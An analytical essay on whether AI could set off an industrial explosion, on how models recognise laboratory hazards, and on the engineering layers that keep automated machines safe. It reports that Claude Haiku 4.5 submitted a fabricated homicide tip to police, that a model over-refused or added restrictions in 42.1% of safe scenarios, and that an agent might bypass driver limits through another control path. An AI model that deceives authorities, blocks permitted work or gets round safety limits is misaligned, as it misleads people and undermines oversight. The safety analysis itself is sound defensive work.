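In a competitive economy, the two terms on the right are the shares of total cost that go to cognitive and physical work. If cognitive work makes up 80% of costs, then *bY*/*P* is 0.2, so *Y* = 0.2*P*/*b*. If AI then makes cognitive work free and unlimited, *a*/*C* falls to zero and output rises to *P*/*b*, five times as much. Output cannot rise further while the amount of physical work stays fixed.

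Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 125 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ and a third for cognitive work, so they get a gain of less than 20%. A forecast reviewed by Cunningham (2025) puts cognitive work at about 60% of the economy, so 80% is generous. The choice of σ matters even more, but the available estimates come from modest changes in wages and prices and may not hold when one kind of work becomes almost free.

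The same formula can be used to estimate how much AI control of equipment could add to output. Suppose agents and machines take over half of the physical work, equal to 10% of the original costs, and do it for almost nothing. With σ at 0.5, this would raise today's output by only 11%. If cognitive work were already free, the same change would double output, from five times the original level to ten. Automating physical work therefore becomes more valuable as cognitive work gets cheaper.

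If machines take over all the physical work, the number of workers no longer limits output. The materials, energy and time needed to build machines still limit it, but factories can keep making more machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models this by giving every machine an operator, either a person or an AI. Once AI can operate all the machines, their number can grow without any more people.

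Connecting AI agents to existing equipment can produce only limited growth. A machine that people staff for 40 hours a week could run for at most 168 hours, or 4.2 times as long. That gain happens only once, so further growth requires more machines.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers what might happen if robot factories built more and better robot factories. It divides the process into three stages.

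In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them, coordinates their projects and improves how whole factories are organised. Forethought estimates a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. It multiplies these gains and concludes that physical output might rise about tenfold.

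*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports that a US manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants. Doubling the number of manual workers also wouldn't double output unless they had more machines and materials.

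In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A set of factories can together make all the parts for more factories and robots, so no single robot has to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that this could fall to about one year if AI could control today's hardware well enough. It expects experience in making robots to double their growth rate after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

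The third stage, manufacturing by very small machines, is far more speculative than the other two. Small things are quicker to build, and Forethought notes that fruit flies can double in number within days and rats within about six weeks. It treats days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines might multiply. The animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show that machines able to make materials such as steel could do the same.

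Forethought expects rapid growth in physical production to start later than rapid growth in software. Office work produces documents and recordings that developers can use for training, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Forethought also expects physical growth to be slower at first. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least every year, compared with one to four years for robot technology. A company can run millions of copies of a new model immediately, but it would need years to build millions of robots. Robots are still unreliable at many ordinary tasks, which fits this order of events.

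### A one-sector example

How fast an automated economy can grow depends on how quickly its capital, meaning its machines and buildings, can produce more capital. If the economy had only one sector, the growth rate would be

*g* = *s* × *Y*/*K* − δ

where *s* is the share of output that owners reinvest, *Y*/*K* is yearly output per unit of capital and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

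Forethought uses figures for US manufacturing in 2022, when $5.4 trillion of capital produced about $2.6 trillion of value. (Its text has billions, an obvious slip.) That makes *Y*/*K* about 0.48. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, the doubling times are:

| Share reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if machines produce twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 43 years | 6.2 years |
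| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 40% | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

Binder notes that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which corresponds to the first row. Reinvesting much more would achieve little, because there would be no one to staff the new factories and output per unit of capital would fall. If robots could staff them, output per unit of capital could stay constant as the economy grew. The example treats the robots' work as free and assumes that the economy can turn any output into new capital.

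### The input-output estimate

An economy can't build a steelworks out of cars, so Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the detailed calculation, using 2017 US data for 398 industries.

For each industry, the data give the materials and services it uses up per dollar of output (*A*), the replacements it needs for worn-out capital (*D*) and the stock of machines and buildings it needs (*B*). The calculation looks for a mix of industries, *x*, that can all grow at the same rate *g* when they reinvest everything:

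*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The equation requires total output to cover the inputs, the replacements and the new capital. The highest growth rate that satisfies it is the fastest the economy can keep growing. With a single industry and no intermediate inputs, the equation reduces to the one-sector formula with full reinvestment.

Binder then replaces the workers. A $30,000 robot body working nearly all the time does the hours of about four people, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the thinking of about 130. The next steps add other costs and delays:

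| Added at each step | Doubling time at present operating hours | Doubling time around the clock, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Twice the mining and fossil-fuel costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for structures | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

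The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years at present operating hours, not counting other costs and delays.

In this economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. In the transition described in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity and other utilities are the slowest important sector to expand. With half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, they take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. The yearly doubling therefore applies only after several years of rebuilding, and it refers to physical production rather than GDP as now measured.

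The result assumes that nearly all work in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy is automated, and that each industry needs inputs in the same proportions at any scale. The second assumption could make the growth estimate too low, since firms could redesign production around cheap robots. Binder thinks this would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. But tables in dollars can also hide a shortage within an industry. A reader suggested in the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that advanced computer chips might be such a bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small part of the capital required, but had not investigated in detail.

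Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation is strong evidence that machines could reproduce themselves quickly if they needed no workers, but it doesn't show whether anyone will build such machines soon.

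### Energy, materials and construction time

Oil is the most limiting natural resource. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of it. Climate effects would limit the use of coal and gas before supply does. Running everything on nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.4 years, and solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to 1.5 years. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

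Copper is more likely to limit growth than iron or aluminium, which are plentiful. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5% copper, and a tenfold larger economy would push them to ore that is roughly 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, although it makes motors and transformers somewhat larger. Limits on materials would probably slow the economy's first few doublings but not prevent them.

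Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. Materials produce nothing while they sit in an unfinished factory. In Binder's model, a two-year delay for every structure lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. The effect is limited because many projects can proceed at once. However, his later calculations assume faster building times, which exclude permits and other regulatory delays.

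### Regulation and demand

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. A country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer and better armed than one that banned them, so banning them everywhere would require lasting agreement among rivals. Nuclear power is a partial counterexample because, by Amodei's account, the technology worked but regulation or misplaced fears substantially reduced its impact. But no country could have doubled its industry every year or two by adopting nuclear power, so the pressure to permit robot factories would be stronger.

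One objection is that people may not want so many goods. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new goods, arms races or owners who want more factories for other reasons.

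If wages fall, workers can buy less, and the owners of machines and AI will decide more of what the economy produces. These owners may reinvest more than workers do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a related change, in which saving shifts towards the automated system as AI does more of the work. The stock of machinery could therefore grow rapidly even while consumer demand is weak, although most people might gain little from that growth.

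### Slow experiments

AI could also raise growth by speeding up science, but Amodei lists five limits on what more intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, constraints from people and laws, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, for instance, and physicists can't settle some questions without a larger particle accelerator.

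Time spent waiting for experiments limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If a research cycle takes four days of thinking and one day of experiment, instant thinking would make the cycle only five times faster. Running experiments in parallel helps when they don't depend on one another, but each new round still can't start until the last one finishes.

The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo took far longer than its reactions required. Each reaction usually took 20 hours, so six in a row would take five days, but the project's six rounds took six months. Better logistics and more automation could shorten much of the remaining time. Animal experiments can take months and human trials years, so there is less room to speed up research that depends on them.

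Amodei still thinks AI could increase the rate of major discoveries of biological tools at least tenfold. He argues that a few talented people made most of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. For example, scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before they used it to edit genes. Such cases suggest that a lack of ideas sometimes limited progress more than a lack of experiments. But these are all successes, so they provide little evidence about projects that failed because the experiments were too slow or expensive.

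Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He also thinks using AI to build better AI will have a smaller effect than many people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A reader of Amodei's essay objected that he gives no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans.

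The economist Phil Trammell pointed out in an interview with Epoch AI that if a neglected constraint has been holding back growth all along, relaxing it could bring a larger gain than expected. A shortage of experimental capacity may be one such constraint. If so, laboratory automation could matter more than one would expect from its small share of costs.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups to predict US growth. The median respondent in every group expected about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of about 1.7%. They also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% in 2050 and AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't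 the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* (2026). An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years.

The economists' reasons included shortages of energy and chips, the years needed to build power plants and robot factories, an ageing population, and the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity. They were also very uncertain. Their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

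Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts assume AI will not improve. That criticism doesn't apply to the rapid scenario, in which economists were asked to assume large improvements. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, rather than about how soon it will arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) similarly attributes the divide largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. Some of the gap may also come from the scenario itself, which described what AI could do and left respondents to judge how widely people would use it. Binder instead starts from an economy that has already automated production.

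In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and then explodes, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti's historical measurements are sensitive to their estimates of past automation. They used a ChatGPT research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year. From this they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did, but halving the estimated rate of automation lowers this minimum to 0.1 percentage points.

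Binder accepts that a few tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Jones and Tonetti's formula also gives a 20-fold gain, without anyone changing jobs, when tasks that account for 5% of costs remain unautomated and σ is 0.5. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is only 3.6-fold. Jones and Tonetti stress that growth eventually slows once these gains run out. Binder puts more weight on how large the gains would be, and he expects machines to learn the last tasks in the meantime.

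### Wages under full automation

Wages could rise before they fall. While robots remain scarce, investors would compete for construction workers and machinery, and Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Cunningham reports that Korinek and Suh forecast output tripling over 15 years while wages rise a little and then collapse once machines can do everything.

The length of the first phase is very uncertain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, workers still receive about half of all income. The gap is this long because the example in effect assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. If computing power grew by 49% a year, the gap would be about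 40 years.

Even before full automation, AI can push wages down if people and AI need the same scarce machines. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI raises wages only if

σₒ > σᵢ × *s*ₖ

Here σₒ measures how easily producers can substitute between machines and work of any kind, σᵢ measures how easily they can substitute AI for people, and *s*ₖ is the share of income that goes to physical capital. If σᵢ is 2 and *s*ₖ is one third, σₒ has to exceed about 0.67 for AI to raise wages. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the substitution between capital and labour, which would mean that AI lowers wages. Other estimates are higher, so whether AI would raise or lower wages is unsettled.

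Once machines can do every task, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the same work equally well. Binder estimates that robots and computing could eventually replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage. At that rate, an employer would pay at most $2.40 an hour for work that now costs $30. Cheaper goods would offset part of the fall in wages, but land and energy might not drop in price as much. People could still earn more in jobs where customers want a human, such as babysitting or singing, and those who owned machines could live on the profits, but everyone else would depend on redistribution.

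### Observations that could settle the dispute

Slow growth today doesn't favour either side, because the forecasts of rapid growth assume more capable AI than exists now. Binder's yearly doubling requires machines that can replace factory workers. Forethought's tenfold gain could come while people still do the physical work, but it requires AI that can take over most office work and direct whole factories. If robots that could cheaply do most factory work became widely available and production still grew by only a few per cent a year, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

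| Measurement | If bottlenecks persist | If an industrial explosion is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the world's robots to double | Stays at several years | Falls towards one year |
| Machinery's share of US output | Stays near 1% | Rises several-fold |
| Electricity production | Grows gradually | Doubles within about five years |
| Share of costs going to tasks only people can do | Stays high or rises | Falls towards zero |
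| Time to build a factory | Stays at one to two years | Falls to about six months |

According to Empiricrafting's *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, the default scenario of Epoch AI's GATE model had world output growing by 23% in 2027. Lower growth that year would be stronger evidence against the model's timing than against the claim that fully automated production could grow quickly.

The most direct evidence would come from a group of factories in which robots did nearly all the work, including making robots and machine tools. Its owners could measure how long the group took to produce equipment equal to its own, counting everything it bought from outside. A laboratory could run a smaller test by adding AI agents without adding equipment, then checking whether the number of reliable results per month rose or only the queue of experiments grew.

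## How machines are kept within safe limits

Forecasts of rapid growth assume that machines will run day and night, often with nobody nearby to stop them. An agent operating them has to recognise hazards, which even strong models often get wrong. Engineers therefore also use several layers of protection to limit what a machine can do, whatever the agent commands. The innermost layers are guards and switches that need no software.

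### How well models recognise hazards

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs from a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The robot stood at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, which is a ventilated enclosure for dangerous chemicals. The 164 tasks ranged from harmless ones to ones a robot should refuse. Models answered multiple-choice questions, then described in their own words what was unsafe, what could happen and what the robot should do.

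OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 92.0% for trained people. On the written answers, it had the best safety score of any model, but scored only 53.7 out of 100, against 87.3 for people. This score averages ten measures, including how closely the answers match experts' lists of hazards, so it isn't the percentage of the time that GPT-5.2 acted safely. More directly, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of the moderate- and high-risk tasks, compared with 5.5% for people.

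Multiple-choice scores predicted written results poorly. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores on the written ones were 41.7 and 51.2. The models also focused on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent containers, which is a serious weakness in laboratories because they use so much glassware.

LabSafety Bench uses more than 3,000 questions to test AI models' knowledge of laboratory hazards, without involving a robot. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, cites the benchmark's results as evidence that models working unsupervised often miss hazards.

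Many of the models in these tests are now old, but newer ones have also done badly. *BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included 60 multiple-choice questions on safety and correct practice, with images of real laboratories. Claude Opus 4.7 got 55.0% right and GPT-5.5 got 28.3%, while chemistry experts got 95.0%. Random guessing would score about 30% on the benchmark's image questions. The highest score for a model, 76.7%, came from ACE-Brain-0-8B, a small model for robots that did worse than Claude overall. On the 21 safety questions in *LabOPBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7. Both sets of questions are too small for a laboratory to rely on when choosing between models.

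*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer to today's best. It used AI-generated scenes of homes, workplaces and factories, because staging real accidents would be dangerous. For each scene, a model had to decide whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. When the scene was a sequence of images, the model could also try to recover from a failure or call a person. To get full marks, it also had to identify the risk and propose a suitable action.

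Claude Opus 5.5 got everything right in 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Most of Claude's wrong decisions were too cautious. It held back or added restrictions in 42.1% of the sequences where it could safely have gone ahead, and it went ahead in 3.4% of those that called for a refusal, a question, precautions or human help. At that rate, a robot that met one such situation an hour would wrongly go ahead about once every 29 hours.

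In sequences where GPT-6 Astra identified the risk and correctly chose to take precautions, it still proposed an inadequate action or inadequate precautions 27.1% of the time.

### Layers of protection

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and emergency stops | People reaching into the machine, movements that someone sees going wrong | Wrong chemicals, dangers that nobody notices in time |
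| Interlocks and relief valves | Specific dangerous conditions, whatever the software commands | Conditions without a sensor or mechanical trigger |
| Limits in the driver | Settings outside a permitted range | Dangerous combinations of permitted settings |
| Simulation of the plan | Overflows, collisions, empty wells | Physical effects missing from the simulation |
| Instructions to the model | Unusual hazards that require judgement | Hazards the model doesn't recognise, instructions it doesn't follow |

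The BenchCel, a machine that stores and moves laboratory plates, is an example of how the hardware layers work. Agilent's *BenchCel Microplate Handler User Guide* describes a clear front panel that keeps people out during operation and a safety circuit that must be closed for the machine to run. Pressing the red emergency button interrupts the circuit and disables the motors, according to Agilent. An agent can't override this with a command, because the motors have no power.

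Agilent's *Emergency stops* warns that momentum may carry a machine's arm to the end of its travel after someone presses the emergency stop button. It recommends a main button that stops every device on the safety circuit at once. It also says not to use an emergency stop to pause a run, because the run may be impossible to resume.

Cutting the power can create a hazard. If a reaction is producing heat, stopping the stirrer or the cooling pump could make it hotter. Designers therefore have to define a safe stop for each machine, which for some machines means leaving the cooling on.

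An interlock works without anyone pressing a button. For example, a door switch can cut the power to an X-ray source as soon as the door opens. Some protection is purely mechanical, such as a rupture disk on a pressure vessel, which bursts at a set pressure even if every computer has failed. Such devices are essential for processes that are too fast for people to follow. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. It recommends limiting the energy available and choosing equipment that can absorb the heat even if the cooling fails completely.

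Limits in the driver are easier to change than hardware. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* explains that a manufacturer can use MHS to restrict a robot arm's speed and angles. But limits on individual settings don't account for their combined effects or for what is in the machine. Running a heated shaker at 70°C may be safe, but not with a sealed tube of volatile solvent inside. An agent might also bypass the driver's limits if it can control the machine another way, such as through the manufacturer's on-screen program.

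*LabGuard* (2026) tries to cover more of these cases by translating written laboratory rules into checks that software applies while an agent works. The rules come from manuals, operating procedures and chemical safety statements. These checks could catch the sealed tube if a rule covers it and the system has a record of what the tube contains.

### What a simulation catches

Google's VERID system requires every part of an experiment to pass a simulation before any machine moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes a virtual copy of the equipment that tracks the position of each plate, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. The software runs the agent's plan on this copy and rejects the plan if, for example, a pipette would enter a covered plate or draw from an empty well.

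In one test, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips needed at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two passes of four.

In another test, the simulation missed a problem. An agent was diluting dyes, and each step should have halved the concentration. For three of the four dyes, the measured concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched a side-view video and saw dense dye staying at the bottom of the wells. Some tips were also pressing against the bottom, which partly blocked them. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over a greater depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

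The simulation missed this because it counted volumes and checked shapes but didn't model how dye settles or how a tip seals against plastic. Here the error only spoiled some dye measurements. With a dangerous chemical, a similar omission could allow an unsafe plan to pass the simulation.

Written instructions can cover hazards that no simulator or circuit was designed to handle. Sun and colleagues found that models performed much less safely without explicit safety rules in their instructions. But a model has to recognize when a rule applies, so a rule about open flasks doesn't help if the model fails to detect the flask.

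### Safe-SDL and the safety filter

*Safe-SDL* combines several of these layers. A command can be valid for a machine and still have a dangerous effect, which the paper calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". *Safe-SDL* therefore puts a small, trusted program called a safety kernel between the agent and the equipment.

The laboratory first sets safety limits, such as maximum temperatures, which chemicals can be combined and which areas a robot may not enter. Each time the AI agent requests an action, the system reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the whole process, because a process can start and end at safe temperatures but overheat in between. If the simulation stays within the limits, the machine carries out the action while sensors detect any departures from the prediction. Finally, the system checks that the result matches the request.

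*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an agent that proposed adding all of a catalyst at once to speed up a reaction. A simulation predicted that the temperature would reach 300°C, so the system rejected the command. The agent then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which allowed time for the cooling to remove the heat. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but doesn't identify the reaction or say when it happened, so the example is more useful as an explanation than as evidence.

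The last software layer is a safety filter, which changes a command only when the command would break a safety condition. Let *x* be the state of the equipment, such as its temperatures and positions, and *u* the command. The state changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *f* covers what would happen anyway and *g* is the effect of the command. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. If the agent asks for *u*(AI), the filter sends the closest command that satisfies the safety condition:

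*u*\* = the *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*(AI)‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + γ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

The first term of the condition is how fast *h* is changing, and γ is a positive constant. The equipment may therefore move towards the edge of the safe region, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Take a shaker that must stay below 70°C. Here *h* is 70 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature. If *u* is the heating rate in degrees per minute and the shaker loses no heat, the condition becomes

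*u* ≤ γ(70 − *T*)

Suppose γ is 0.5 per minute and the agent commands heating at 5°C per minute. At 40°C the filter allows up to 15°C per minute, so the command passes unchanged. Above 60°C the filter reduces the heating rate, to 1°C per minute at 68°C and to zero at 70°C.

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the model of the equipment is accurate, the sensors work and the controls are strong enough. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the filter will let the shaker reach 75°C. If a reaction in the shaker adds 10 degrees per minute, the filter needs 9 degrees per minute of cooling at 68°C. If the cooler can provide only 5, no available command satisfies the condition, and only an earlier check of the plan could have prevented the problem.

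### Functional safety levels

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions work with a stated, very low failure rate. "Cut the motor's power when the door opens" is one such function. It fails dangerously if the door opens and the motor keeps running. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions that machines rely on often or continuously:

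| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Testing alone can hardly demonstrate such rates. If dangerous failures occur randomly at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

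e^(−λ*T*)

To be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, testers need about 3 million hours of operation without a single one, which would take one machine 342 years. If the true rate were one per million hours, the chance of seeing no dangerous failures in that time would be about 5%.

A thousand machines could accumulate those hours in about four months. But the tests would have to resemble real use, and the result would apply only to the version tested. AI companies release new models every few months, and a new model, or the same model with new instructions, could behave differently, so in practice nobody can certify a language model for such a function by testing it.

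*Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy after a run of incident-free operations, typically hundreds. But 300 incident-free operations show only that incidents probably occur in fewer than 1% of operations. That may be good enough for moving coloured water between wells, but not for keeping a robot arm away from someone's head.

Engineers reach the higher safety levels by using simple parts with known failure rates and by duplicating them. Suppose a protective circuit has two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If the system checks both every day and they fail independently, both will be broken at the same time only about once in 400 million hours. If 2% of failures affect both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, both will be broken about once in 5 million hours, almost always because of a shared cause.

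Having one copy of a model check another is of limited value because both may overlook the same object, such as a glass flask. A door switch is a better second check because it doesn't depend on recognising anything in an image.

TNW argues that a driver file restricting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. If people rely on that file for protection, the software that enforces its limits needs a known failure rate, which an ordinary laboratory computer doesn't have.

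### How far a person must stay from a robot arm

Response time matters as much as reliability. A robot without a fence can use sensors to detect an approaching person and stop before they meet. ISO, the international standards body, published a method for calculating the necessary distance in 2016, and brought its rules on robots that work near people into the main robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. In simplified form, the distance is

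*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ the robot's. *T*ᵣ is the time from detection until the robot starts to brake, and *T*ₛ is the time it takes to brake. *B* is the distance the arm travels while braking. *C* allows for errors in measurement and for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual value in such calculations, and the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The arm brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds, and the allowance *C* is 10 centimetres. An ordinary safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to respond. If a language model takes 2 seconds to decide whether to stop, the total response time is 2.1 seconds.

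| Part of the distance | Safety controller | With a 2-second model response |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.64 m | 3.84 m |
| Arm moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 2.10 m |
| Arm moving while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 0.99 m | 6.19 m |

The distance grows from about one metre to about six, which is more space than many laboratories have. Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second would reduce it only to about 4.5 metres, because the person keeps walking while the model computes. A real installation may need more space, since the allowance for some floor-level scanners is close to a metre.

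The usual solution is to connect the sensor directly to the robot's safety controller. The agent can still decide which plate to pick up, but it has no part in deciding whether the robot stops. Some small arms instead limit their force so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone, but this protection only works if the arm isn't holding something dangerous, such as a needle or a hot dish.

### What six blocked faults can prove

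According to noze, the only evidence on safe behaviour from the published pilots is Carnegie Mellon's test, in which its MHS system blocked all six faults.

If the six had been a random sample of possible faults, the lowest blocking rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence would satisfy

*p*⁶ = 0.05

so *p* is about 61%. In other words, a system that let through almost four faults in ten would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. To show that it blocks at least 99%, the team would need 299 faults in a row without a miss.

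The team also chose the six rather than sampling them at random, and all six were present before the run began and could be detected by a camera or a device's status signal. A plate slipping from the gripper halfway through a run, a person reaching under the arm, or a harmful command from the agent would be a different kind of test. noze's account also leaves out how often the system blocked runs that were fine, which matters because people tend to switch off protection that keeps interrupting their work.

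The test shows that the system could refuse to start in six realistic situations. Without such checks, the arm might have tried to load a plate into a reader already in use.

### Accidents on record

Robots were killing people, mostly in factories, long before language models existed. In 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, and the arm of an automated retrieval system struck and killed him. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki plant in Japan killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had entered its area without fully shutting it down. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, most of them involving stationary robots.

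Williams and Urada both died inside the working area of a machine that could still move. Maintenance workers now switch off the power and put their own padlock on the switch, so that nobody can restart the machine while they are inside. This precaution will matter more if an AI agent can start a machine at any hour from another building.

Robots can also cause expensive damage without hurting anyone. In 2021 three robots collided at the British online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London, and started a fire.

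Records from automated laboratories are much sparser. *Safe-SDL* lists reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robots that collided because their sensors were blocked or their maps incomplete, and systems that misidentified materials and combined incompatible ones. It also mentions biological experiments in which departures from the protocol weakened containment. It gives no dates, places or injuries for these incidents.

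In one reported case, an AI-directed synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument that identified products by mass couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the next step could have been dangerous if the by-product had reacted differently. The laboratory then added a second method of analysis that doesn't rely on mass.

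The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that AI-run laboratories are safe. Few such laboratories exist, most handle small quantities, and they have little reason to publicise near misses. *Safe-SDL* recommends that these laboratories count incidents per hour of operation, group them by severity, and share the records. Until they do, outsiders can't compare their risk with that of laboratories where people do the work by hand.

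## Harmful commands from agents, intruders and customers

Guards, interlocks and safety filters mostly protect against accidents. A machine that is working properly can still do harm if it carries out a command that nobody should have sent. Such a command may come from an AI agent that oversteps its task, an intruder who breaks into a network, or a customer who orders an experiment with a dangerous purpose.

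### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, going by the dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

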